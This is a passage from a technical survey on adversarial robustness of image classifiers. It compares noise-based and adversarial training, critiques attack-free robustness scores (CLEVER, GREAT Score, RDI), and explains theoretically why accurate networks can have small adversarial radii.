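- Training on random noise. Three versions add one uniform, Gaussian or Laplace perturbation to each image. A fourth, the method of Robey and colleagues, draws many perturbations and trains on the average loss over the worst few per cent of them. This average is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR.
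- AT-PR, which runs several PGD attacks on each image and trains on the adversarial example with the largest failing region around it.

The table gives their results for a small residual network on CIFAR-10. The two noise columns show average probabilistic robustness when each input entry changes by a uniform random amount of up to 0.03 (about 8/255) or 0.12 (about 31/255).

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.12 | Seconds per epoch |
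|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 99.55% | 94.55% | 25 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 99.63% | 94.72% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 160 |

Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial training improves robustness to both attacks and noise, but lowers clean accuracy and widens the gap in robustness between training and test images. After PGD training, probabilistic robustness at 0.03 was 11.4 points higher on training images than on test images, compared with 4.8 points after training on uniform noise. Training on noise keeps clean accuracy high and this gap small, but gives almost no protection against attacks. They cautiously suggest that separate training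 methods for random noise may have little practical use, since adversarial training already improves robustness to noise.

That conclusion depends heavily on which images they count. Their noise scores include only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, so an adversarially trained network's errors on clean images don't lower its score. Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives roughly the share of all test images classified correctly under noise (slightly too low, since noise occasionally corrects an error). At 0.03, standard training then scores 92.6%, training on uniform noise 93.3% and PGD only 83.5%. Even at 0.08, the best noise-trained network (Laplace) scores 90.2%, against 85.7% for the best adversarially trained one (KL-PGD). At 0.12, KL-PGD leads with 82.9%, against 79.6% for the best noise-trained network (Gaussian). Under moderate noise, adversarial training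 therefore loses more correct answers than it gains.

Robey and colleagues had counted all images, which Zhang and colleagues call a possible inconsistency because a consistently wrong prediction shouldn't count as robust. But the original definition compares each prediction with the correct label, so it doesn't count wrong predictions as robust. Under that definition, the CVaR method had a quantile accuracy of 88.55% on CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.01, compared with 82.32% for PGD training and 79.17% for standard training. Both ways of counting are legitimate, since leaving out misclassified images isolates the effect of noise, while including them shows how often the network is right in noisy conditions.

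### Random faults or deliberate attacks

Researchers disagree about whether average-case or worst-case robustness matters more in use. Mangal and colleagues argue that worst-case definitions are too strict when nobody is trying to cause an error, because a failure on a very unlikely input may be acceptable. Levy and Katz compare networks with jet engines, which regulators certify even though they occasionally fail. Manufacturers calculate how often an engine fails and show that the whole aircraft remains safe. Levy and Katz likewise want to know how often a scratched lens or disrupted signal will cause a misclassification. Webb and colleagues add that a network in a self-driving car will almost certainly have some adversarial examples, and a manufacturer who knows only that they exist can't decide whether the car is safe enough.

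Robey and colleagues also studied how robustness affects accuracy, using linear classifiers on a simple problem with two Gaussian classes. Requiring robustness to every perturbation up to a given ℓ2 size lowers accuracy, and this loss remains however many entries an input has. If the classifier may fail on any fixed share of the perturbations, however small, the loss shrinks towards zero as the number of entries grows. With 3,072 entries and perturbations of ℓ2 size up to 0.5, a linear classifier needs a margin of 0.5 to withstand all of them but only about 0.021 to withstand 99%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the case for this compromise between average and worst case.

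One objection to random sampling is that an attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random. The network with the quantile accuracy of 88.55% had an adversarial accuracy of 0.71%, slightly below the 1.25% of a network with standard training. Anyone able to run PGD could make it fail on almost every image, even though only a small share of perturbations cause failure.

Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, reply to this objection that the share of failing perturbations decides the vote in randomized smoothing, so a base classifier with few failures is preferable even if its nearest adversarial example is closer. This is correct, but the protection then comes from the vote, not from the network alone. They also found that the largest budget at which failures remain very rare correlates strongly with the distances that white-box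 attacks find, which makes sampling useful for a rough comparison of networks. This correlation can fail when designers train a network for random noise. In the results of Robey and colleagues, such training raised quantile accuracy by nine points while adversarial accuracy stayed close to zero.

Random sampling can't replace worst-case measures where deliberate attacks are possible, unless the system uses the vote. Where attacks aren't possible, the average case is the right thing to measure, but the published tests measure it only in part. They mostly add independent noise to every pixel, which looks nothing like a scratch on a lens, and a network may handle one much better than the other. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the real distribution of inputs is usually unknown and propose a standard one as a substitute.

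The tolerances are also much looser than those of safety engineering. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a failure probability of 1% per image would mean about 1,000 errors an hour. The aviation guidance that Levy and Katz cite limits the most serious failures to a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. A system can tolerate isolated errors by combining several images, but only if the errors don't all share a cause, such as the same scratch.

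## Scores computed without running an attack

An attack takes many steps per image, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure robustness without searching for adversarial examples. Their scores are based on the slope of the network's output (CLEVER), the network's confidence (GREAT Score) or the arrangement of its internal features (RDI).

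### CLEVER

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, based the CLEVER score on a simple bound. Let g be the margin, which is the logit of the predicted label minus the logit of a rival label. The rival can win only if g falls to zero. If g never falls by more than L per unit of distance, this takes an alteration of size at least g/L. With several rivals j, the smallest ratio counts:

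r(x) ≥ min_j g_j(x) / L_j.

L_j is the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of g_j within distance R of the image. The bound is valid only up to R, so Weng and colleagues cap it at R.

In the DeepFool example, raising one entry by s/255 changed the margin to 8 − 2s − s², and the radius was 2/255. The slope of the margin has magnitude 2 at the image and 6 at s = 2. With R = 2/255, the steepest slope is 6 and the bound is (8/6)/255 ≈ 1.33/255, which is below the true radius. With R = 5/255, the steepest slope is 12 and the bound drops to about 0.67/255.

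CLEVER uses samples because nobody can check every point near an image. Weng and colleagues draw 1,024 random points within R, compute the gradient at each, record the steepest slope, and repeat this 500 times. The 500 maxima probably all lie below the true one, so the researchers extrapolate using extreme value theory, which describes how the maxima of large samples behave. When a quantity has a finite upper limit, its sample maxima tend to follow a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end point. Weng and colleagues fit this distribution to the 500 maxima and use its end point as L.

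The result is an estimate, not a proof, and it can be too high. A goodness-of-fit test accepted the curve for nearly all images, but this test compares the curve only with the sampled slopes. If no sample reaches the region with the steepest slopes, the end point will be too low and the score too high. In the example, if all the samples landed close to the image, their slopes would be near 2 and the score would be near 4, twice the true radius. Random sampling covers high-dimensional spaces poorly. In an ℓ2 ball of radius 5 around a CIFAR-10 image, a random point typically lies only about 0.09 from the image in any one direction.

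Comparisons with attacks confirm the problem, because a valid lower bound can never exceed the distance of an adversarial example. These are some of the average ℓ2 results:

| Network and target label | CLEVER score | Distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, any wrong label | 0.072 | 0.195 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, runner-up label | 0.134 | 0.212 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer, runner-up label | 0.599 | 0.262 |
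| MNIST, bounded ReLUs, least likely label | 3.312 | 2.349 |

In the last two rows, the score is higher than the attack's distance. This happened for 15% to 25% of the images on Inception v3, depending on the target label, and for at most 4% on ResNet-50 and MobileNet. Weng and colleagues report that the excess on Inception v3 was fairly small.

CLEVER also takes a lot of computation. It needs 512,000 gradients per image for each rival label, while the largest attack ensemble of Scionis and colleagues makes 12,000 queries.

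### Masked gradients and CLEVER

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample. It adds a step to an undefended network that rounds each input pixel to one of 255 brightness levels. Stored images have the same precision, so the predictions hardly change. But rounding masks the gradients, so every gradient that CLEVER samples is zero and the network is scored as highly robust. Gradient masking therefore inflates CLEVER scores in the same way as it inflates robustness measured by attacks.

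CLEVER's theory doesn't cover functions with jumps, such as rounding. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which the theory does cover. If the ramps are narrow enough, CLEVER's samples will almost certainly miss them. He added that rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can also make gradients vanish, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied that the score is a tool for designers, who know how their network processes its input. A designer can handle a rounding step with BPDA, the smooth substitute described earlier. CLEVER also works with logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't affect it. In the earlier cat example, multiplying the logits by 100 would multiply both the margin and the slope by 100, leaving the score unchanged.

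In a test of BPDA on 100 ImageNet images, the average score for the runner-up label was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 when the network first reduced each colour to eight levels, and 0.115 when it first compressed the image as a JPEG. Both changes lowered the score, so gradient masking did not inflate it.

This reply covers only masking that the tester knows about, so it does not answer Goodfellow's point that CLEVER gives no warning of other cases. BPDA also repairs attacks, so CLEVER has no advantage over them here.

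The same paper adds a version for smooth networks that accounts for curvature. If b is the slope at the image and the curvature never exceeds a, a change of size r lowers the margin by at most br + ar²/2. In the DeepFool example, a and b are both 2 and the margin is 8, so solving 2r + r² = 8 gives r = 2, the exact radius. But CLEVER has to estimate a from samples too. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the average score for the runner-up label was 0.024 with the original version and 0.026 with the new one. The attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.101.

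### GREAT Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, proposed a much faster method that needs only the network's output. For an image x with correct label y, let p_k be the network's confidence in label k, between 0 and 1. The score of the image is

g(x) = √(π/2) · max{p_y − max_{k≠y} p_k, 0}.

The constant is about 1.25. If a network gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.2 on a picture of a cat, the score is about 1.25 × (0.7 − 0.2) ≈ 0.63. A misclassified image scores zero.

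GREAT Score averages g over images from a generative model, which stands in for the unknown data distribution. For each image, the tester picks a class at random, draws a random vector z (the latent code) from a normal distribution, uses the generator G to produce an image G(z) of that class, and runs the classifier on it once. Li and colleagues present the average as a certified lower bound on the mean ℓ2 radius over the generator's images.

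They also prove how many images are enough. To keep the sampling error below a with probability 1 − δ, their theorem asks for

n ≥ 32e · ln(2/δ) / a².

For an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, the theorem calls for about 32,000 images, or about 50,000 if we include the factor of 1.25 that the proof leaves out. The paper's experiments used 500, but the theorem is very loose. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality instead, which requires only about 290 images for the same precision. With 500 images, the error is at most about 0.08 at the same confidence level. Neither result covers the difference between generated and real images.

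That difference matters. Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack on generated CIFAR-10 images for 17 networks from RobustBench, and every network was 5 to 14 points more accurate than on the real test images. The order of the networks also changed. The table shows the rank correlations between the different rankings, with the results after tuning in brackets:

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, 17 networks | ImageNet, 5 networks |
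|---|---|---|
| GREAT Score and RobustBench | 0.66 (0.90) | 0.80 |
| AutoAttack on generated images and RobustBench | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| GREAT Score and AutoAttack on the same generated images | 0.37 (0.69) | 0.90 |

The tuning changes how the network turns logits into confidences, so that the order of the scores matches the distances found by Carlini and Wagner's attack as closely as possible. The tuned score therefore depends on an attack. Li and colleagues tried four output functions and kept the one that worked best. With a tuned softmax, the most common output function, the correlation with RobustBench was −0.50.

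The untuned score took 0.007 to 0.038 seconds per image, compared with 3.6 to 61 seconds for AutoAttack. Li and colleagues report a speedup of 800 to 2,000 times, but the times they list give ratios from about 450 to 1,800.

### Are attack-based rankings unstable?

Li and colleagues argue that a fixed test set may represent the data distribution poorly. They ranked ImageNet networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack on 10,000 randomly chosen images, repeated this 100 times, and compared each ranking with the one from all 50,000 images. The average correlation was 0.907.

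Sampling error can reorder networks with similar scores, but it would rarely reorder the five ImageNet networks in the table above. The two closest are 0.92 points apart, and samples of 10,000 images would swap them at most about one time in 20. The average correlation would then stay above 0.99, so the lower figure presumably comes from a larger set of networks with closer scores.

Using more real images would solve the problem. A correlation of 0.907 is also higher than GREAT Score's agreement with RobustBench before tuning. Li and colleagues call the two methods complementary.

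### The claim of a certified lower bound

If GREAT Score were a certified lower bound, no network could have a mean radius below its score. An undefended CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78%, like the one on RobustBench, would have a GREAT Score of about 1.16 (0.9478 × 0.98 × 1.25) if its confidence margin were 0.98 whenever it was right. But the attack in the CLEVER experiments fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network with alterations that averaged 0.195, and a large undefended ImageNet network with alterations of only 0.21.

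The cat example shows the contradiction on a single image. The confidence margin was 0.76, which gives a score of 0.95, but the radius was 4/255, or 0.016. Multiplying the logits by 100 would raise the score to 1.25 and leave the radius unchanged. A designer could do this to any network, so if the certificate were valid, every network would have an ℓ2 radius of at least about 1.25 on every image it classifies correctly.

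The error is in the last step of the proof in the paper's appendix. The proof uses a lemma about functions with values between 0 and 1. If such a function is averaged over Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 added to its input, the average changes by at most √(2/π), or about 0.80, per unit of ℓ2 distance. Dividing a margin by this bound multiplies it by about 1.25, which explains the constant in the score.

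In GREAT Score, however, the Gaussian variable is the latent code z. The lemma bounds how much the average margin changes when the code shifts from z to z + δ, which changes the image from G(z) to G(z + δ). The proof applies this bound to G(z) + δ, where an attacker alters the image itself, but the lemma doesn't cover that case. The proof also adds the same δ to every image, whereas an attacker can choose a different one for each.

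The certificate therefore depends on the unstated assumption that the network's confidence margin changes by at most 0.80 per unit of ℓ2 change in the image. In the cat example, the margin falls from 0.76 to zero over a distance of 0.016, about 60 times the assumed maximum rate.

The assumption does hold for the smoothed classifiers described in the previous section. If the confidences are averaged over copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of at least 1.25σ times the margin. The GREAT Score formula corresponds to σ = 1, which is noise strong enough to hide an image whose entries run from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.25, the formula could certify a radius of at most 0.31. The networks in the experiments were not smoothed.

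Li and colleagues checked the bound on 20 generated images, and each score was below the distance found by an attack. The average score was also below the average attack distance for all 17 CIFAR-10 networks. But they included only networks with adversarial accuracy above zero, so these checks left out the undefended networks, for which the bound is most likely to fail.

### Face recognition services and separate classes

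Because GREAT Score needs only a classifier's outputs, an outsider can compute it for a commercial service. Li and colleagues tested six online services that classify faces by gender, using 500 generated faces in each of four groups: old, young, with glasses and without glasses. All six services had lower scores for faces with glasses than for faces without. The gap was largest for BetaFace (0.547 with glasses, 0.973 without) and smallest for Baidu (0.931 and 1.134). Young faces scored lower than old ones on every service.

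To check the results, they ran Square Attack on one service, DeepFace, with an ℓ2 budget of 2:

| DeepFace | Old | Young | With glasses | Without glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREAT Score | 0.979 | 0.774 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
| Accuracy under Square Attack | 84.4% | 72.6% | 65.8% | 89.0% |

In each pair, the same group is weaker under both the attack and the score. The attack was weak, though, using 100 queries per image instead of AutoAttack's 5,000. Both measures also fall when a service misclassifies unaltered faces, so the gaps between groups may partly reflect differences in clean accuracy. The correct labels came from another classifier, which could also be less accurate on faces with glasses. Comparisons between services are even less reliable, because each service may scale its confidences differently.

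Shah and colleagues calculated the score separately for each class of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. "Cat" was the lowest-scoring CIFAR-10 class for 13 of the 17 networks and "dog" for the other four. Networks with higher average scores tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. Because the certificate fails, these figures describe how confidently the networks recognise each class, which may not match how well they withstand attacks.

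### Scores based on features

The Robustness Difference Index (RDI) looks at the network's internal features. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, run the test images through the network, take the feature vector of each from a late layer, and group the vectors by predicted label. They then compute two distances:

- IntraD is the average distance of the vectors from the centre of their own class.
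- InterD is the average distance of the class centres from their common centre.

RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD).

If the class centres lie 10 units from the common centre and the vectors lie 6 units from their class centres, RDI is 0.4. Tight, well-separated classes give a value close to 1. Multiplying all the features by a constant doesn't change RDI, so a designer can't inflate it by rescaling, as they can with GREAT Score.

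On each of five image data sets, RDI ranked the six or seven tested networks in the same order as their average accuracy under four attacks. ROBY, an older score based on similar distances, did not. RDI took 4.4 seconds per network on average, compared with 133 seconds for a PGD attack.

But the attacks in this comparison were weak. On CIFAR-10, PGD took ten steps of 0.0025 with a budget of 0.1, so it could use at most a quarter of the budget. The networks had ordinary training, yet their average accuracy under the attacks was between 9% and 25%. A strong attack would probably have reduced all of them to about zero at this budget, which is more than three times the usual 8/255. RDI may therefore be predicting which undefended networks best resist weak attacks.

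In a separate comparison, adversarial training raised RDI for almost every network. Talluri also reports a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.82 between a modified RDI and AutoAttack results on ten defended networks.

Robustness depends on how far apart the classes are in feature space and on how quickly the features move when the image changes. Unlike CLEVER, RDI measures only the distances. Suppose two networks produce identical features on every test image, but the second also reacts strongly to a faint pattern that none of these images contains. Both have the same RDI, although an attacker could easily fool the second network by adding the pattern.

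### What a high rank correlation can show

GREAT Score and RDI rely on rank correlation as evidence that they measure robustness. With few networks, a high correlation can easily be due to chance. A random ranking of five networks has a one in 15 chance (8 of 120 orderings) of a correlation of at least 0.8. Researchers who try many candidate scores will also find some that correlate well by luck. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 106 benchmark scores with adversarial accuracy and found a wide range of correlations, some of which changed considerably with the budget.

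How well a score agrees with measured robustness also depends on the attack used to measure it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested the same networks with AutoAttack and with a weaker test, and the two sets of results had a rank correlation of only 0.64. Mean robustness was 0.2 under the weaker test and 0.04 under AutoAttack. A score that ranked the networks exactly as the weaker test did would therefore have a rank correlation of 0.64 with AutoAttack.

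Tuning a score makes its correlation with other measures harder to interpret. Shah and colleagues tune GREAT Score without attacks, by matching its ranking of the networks to their ranking by clean accuracy. They report that this raises the correlation with RobustBench on CIFAR-10 from 0.66 to 0.87, but the tuned scores in their appendix give only about 0.52. They acknowledge that clean accuracy and robustness may rise together only within one family of defences. The undefended network on RobustBench is an exception, since it is accurate but not robust at all.

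Even a genuine correlation between a score and robustness may not hold for a new kind of defence. Most networks on the leaderboard use some form of adversarial training. Better training can make these networks both more robust and more confident on clean images, so confidence predicts robustness among them. It stops doing so when a defence raises confidence in some other way, such as by multiplying the logits.

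Such a failure would barely lower the correlation. Suppose a score ranks 100 known networks perfectly by robustness, and somebody adds a network that is the least robust of all but gets the highest score. The rank correlation falls only from 1 to 0.94, but anyone who chose the network with the highest score would now get the least robust one.

The risk grows when designers optimise the score directly. Song and colleagues suggest building RDI into training as an alternative to adversarial training that needs less computation. A network could then learn to separate the features of clean images without becoming any harder to attack, and its RDI would no longer be evidence of robustness.

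A more demanding test would include undefended networks, networks with masked gradients, and defences that adaptive attacks have since broken. If a score is presented as a lower bound on the distance from each image to its nearest adversarial example, testers don't need a correlation, because they can refute the bound by finding a single adversarial example closer than the score.

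## Why an accurate classifier can have small radii

An undefended network can label nearly 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and still have an adversarial accuracy of zero. Proposed causes of such gaps include the data, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, and what networks learn in training. The simplest explanation is that many tiny changes to an input add up, which happens even in a linear classifier.

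### The radius of a linear classifier

Suppose the sign of the score f(x) = w·x + b decides between two labels, and f(x) is positive for a correctly labelled input. An alteration δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d. If every entry may move by up to ε, the attacker lowers this sum the most by moving each entry the full ε against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by

ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁.

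The label changes once this fall reaches f(x), so the ℓ∞ radius is f(x)/‖w‖₁, as stated in the first section. In the DeepFool example, the weights are 3 and 4 and the score is 0.5, so the radius is 0.5/7 ≈ 0.071.

If the signs are random instead, most of the terms cancel and the score typically changes by ε‖w‖₂. With d equal weights, ‖w‖₁ is √d times as large as ‖w‖₂, so for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 entries, a deliberate change would move the score about 55 times as far as a random one. This is why a classifier can have high probabilistic robustness and a small radius.

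### Weak features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a model of data in which this effect ruins an almost perfect classifier. A simplified version has 10,000 features and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each feature is an independent normal variable with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1. The sign of one feature matches y with probability 51.2%. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its sign matches y with probability Φ(3), or 99.87%.

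If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label, the mean changes from 0.03y to −0.03y and accuracy drops to Φ(−3), or 0.13%. Shifts of 0.06 with random signs typically move the average by only 0.0006, which lowers accuracy by about 0.002 percentage points.

Each feature has a weight of 1/10,000 here, so ‖w‖₁ = 1 and the radius of a correctly classified input is just the distance of its average from zero. This gives the whole robustness curve, A(ε) = Φ((0.03 − ε)/0.01):

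| Budget ε | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accuracy | 99.87% | 97.7% | 84.1% | 50% | 15.9% | 0.13% |

No other classifier could do better at ε = 0.03, because an attacker with that budget can shift both classes to a mean of zero. The two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can beat random guessing.

The original model adds one strong feature, which equals the label with probability p (say 0.95) and its opposite otherwise. A budget below 1 can't reverse its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that higher clean accuracy has a price. If the budget is at least twice the mean of the weak features, any classifier with a clean error rate of at most e has an adversarial accuracy of at most

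e · p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% limits adversarial accuracy to 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%.

If an attacker reverses the weak features of a class +1 example whose strong feature is right, the result looks exactly like an unaltered class −1 example whose strong feature is wrong. Unaltered examples with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 1% total error misclassifies at most a fifth of them. It must therefore misclassify at least four fifths of the attacked examples that look the same. Its adversarial accuracy is at most 0.95 × 1/5 = 19%, and the few attacked examples with a wrong strong feature can't raise this limit. More training data wouldn't raise it either, because the theorem covers every possible classifier.

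Another theorem compares training methods for a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, when the weak features are slightly stronger. Ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% adversarial accuracy, while adversarial training makes both accuracies equal to p.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern with linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to features weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored them. As they let ordinary training use more of these features, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. The model may also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since networks trained on the same kind of data would learn the same weak features.

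### Concentration of measure

The limits above depend on how the two classes overlap. Another argument applies to any classifier that makes some errors, wherever the class boundaries are. It relies on concentration of measure, the tendency in many high-dimensional distributions for nearly all points to lie close to any region that isn't extremely improbable.

Suppose each of the d entries of an input is an independent standard normal variable. Let E be the region where the classifier is wrong, and let α be its probability. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) generalised in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, implies that the share of points within an ℓ2 distance t of E is at least

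Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + t).

For α = 1%, Φ⁻¹(α) is −2.33, so at least half of all points lie within t = 2.33 standard deviations of an error, whatever the classifier. A typical point in 3,072 dimensions lies about √3,072 ≈ 55 standard deviations from the centre, so 2.33 standard deviations is only about 4% of that distance.

Among error regions with the same probability, one that lies beyond a flat boundary is the hardest to reach, because no other shape has fewer points within a given distance. For example, if the classifier is wrong whenever the first entry exceeds 2.33, an attacker needs to change only that entry, and half of all points need a change of at most 2.33.

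Making the classifier more accurate helps surprisingly little:

| Error rate | Distance that reaches half of all points | Distance that reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.61 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5.42 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 |

The argument uses the error-region definition, so it does not apply to a perfect classifier. It also assumes that the data vary equally in all directions. Prescott and colleagues extended it to Gaussians with unequal spread, where the distances are proportional to the largest standard deviation in any direction.

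The third assumption is the ℓ2 norm. Under ℓ∞, getting from the centre to the flat boundary at 2.33 in the first entry still means changing that entry by 2.33 standard deviations, which is not a small change. If the boundary cuts diagonally across all 3,072 entries, a change of 0.042 standard deviations in each is enough. So for ℓ∞ attacks on such data, geometry alone doesn't make small radii inevitable. They arise when the errors depend on many entries at once, as they do for the classifier that averages weak features.

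### Concentration in real images

Real images aren't Gaussian, so Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated concentration from image data. They looked for an error region that contains at least 5% of CIFAR-10 images but has as few other images as possible within 8/255 of it. Their method covers the dense clusters of images with boxes and treats everything outside the boxes as the error region. The best region contained 5.94% of the test images, and 18.13% were in it or within 8/255 of it. Concentration would therefore allow an adversarial accuracy of about 82%.

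They also compared such regions with adversarially trained networks of similar clean accuracy:

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Clean error, network | Error under attack, network | Size of error region | Size including images within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.20% | 10.70% | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.70% | 52.96% | 14.22% | 29.21% |

The MNIST network was close to the estimated limit, but the CIFAR-10 network was far from it. Prescott and colleagues then searched for error regions with a flat boundary, for which the linear radius formula gives the exact distance from every image to the boundary. This raised the estimated limit that concentration places on adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 82% to above 93%. The best networks described earlier reach about 75%, so concentration doesn't explain most of their errors under attack.

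These estimates don't show that anyone can build such a classifier. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that they found only an error region, and that learning a classifier with that region might be much harder or even infeasible. The classifier would also have to be right everywhere outside its error region, including on altered images that fall between two classes.

### Separated classes

Whether that is possible depends on how far apart the classes are. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest distances in each data set were:

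| Data set | From test to training images | Between training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet classes), the researchers first removed a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images.

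If all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and have a radius of at least r on every image by giving each input the label of the nearest class. Suppose an attacker moves a cat image by 0.031, and every other class is at least 0.212 from the original. The altered image is at most 0.031 from the cat class and at least 0.181 from any other, so the label stays "cat".

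Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in these image tasks. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, however, the classes overlap, because normal variables can take any value and the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class.

However, the theorem requires the whole classes to be separated, which a finite sample can't establish. In a sample of 60,000 points from the weak-features model above, half from each class, any two points from different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 features. The sample would look extremely well separated at a budget of 0.03, but no classifier can be more than 50% accurate on new data under attack at that budget. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution. For photographs,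 a better reason to believe in separation is that people still recognise images altered by 8/255.

### Why training may not find a robust classifier

The nearest-class rule requires knowing every image in each class, while a learner has only a sample of them. The table shows that a test image is far from training images of other classes, but it may be just as far from those of its own class, so a nearest-neighbour classifier built from the training set can misclassify it.

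Results from Yang and colleagues show the same difficulty in neural networks. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network was 99.84% accurate on unaltered training images and about 93% accurate on them under a ten-step PGD attack. On test images, the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. The network could therefore classify the training images both accurately and robustly, but much of this did not carry over to new images.

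Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed the gap between adversarial accuracy on training images and on test images. With one version of TRADES, the gap fell from 42.65 to 26.49 percentage points, and adversarial accuracy on test images rose from 48.58% to 52.32%.

Finding a classifier that is robust as well as accurate may also take more computation or data. Yang and colleagues cite a 2018 example by Bubeck and colleagues in which it takes far more computation than finding one that is only accurate. Schmidt and colleagues, also in 2018, showed that learning robustly can require much more data. In their Gaussian model, as Salvatore and colleagues summarise it, the number of examples needed grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

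### Larger images

If small changes add up over many entries, larger images should be easier to attack. In June 2026 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this on the same pictures at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images that the network had to match to one of ten generators. They trained 192 networks, one for each combination of picture set, size, architecture and defence.

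For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per entry within which PGD broke 90% of the correctly classified images. From 64 to 400 pixels, this figure fell by a factor of 15 for seeds, 6 for food and 23 for generated images, taking the most robust network at each size. The table converts the results to a typical change per entry (root mean square) and a total ℓ2 size:

| Pictures | Per entry, 64 pixels | Per entry, 400 pixels | ℓ2 size, 64 pixels | ℓ2 size, 400 pixels |
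|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Generated | 2.1/255 | 0.4/255 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The larger images needed smaller changes per entry but a larger total change, so whether they are easier to attack depends on the measure. If a network first shrank the large image to 64 pixels by averaging, the required mean squared change would stay the same. If the ℓ2 radius stayed the same instead, the mean squared change would fall by a factor of 39, because the large images have 39 times as many entries. The measured mean squared change fell by factors of 6 to 23, so the networks for large images were easier to attack than networks that shrank the images first would have been. This is probably because they also used fine detail that the smaller images lack.

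Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues doubt that concentration theorems explain the trend. One such theorem, by Shafahi and colleagues, requires each class to be spread fairly evenly over the space of possible images. But Malekzadeh Goradel's team estimated the volume of a box around each class and found that it shrank at least exponentially as the number of entries grew. Even at 32 pixels per side, the theorem would apply to an average class of seeds only for changes of about half the brightness range per entry. The estimates relied on 36 to 100 altered copies of each picture and may understate how spread out the classes are, but half the brightness range is far larger than a few steps of 1/255.

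The theory also covers attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. If that label covers at least a fraction V of all possible images, aiming for it increases the theoretical bound on ℓ2 distance by only about √(ln(1/V)/π), whatever the number of entries. For V = 10%, the increase is 0.86. The proof again assumes evenly spread classes. In the experiments, aiming for a label required 3.5 to 3.8 times the mean squared change of an ordinary attack at 64 pixels, and 2.3 to 3.9 times at 400 pixels.

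### Exponential misalignment

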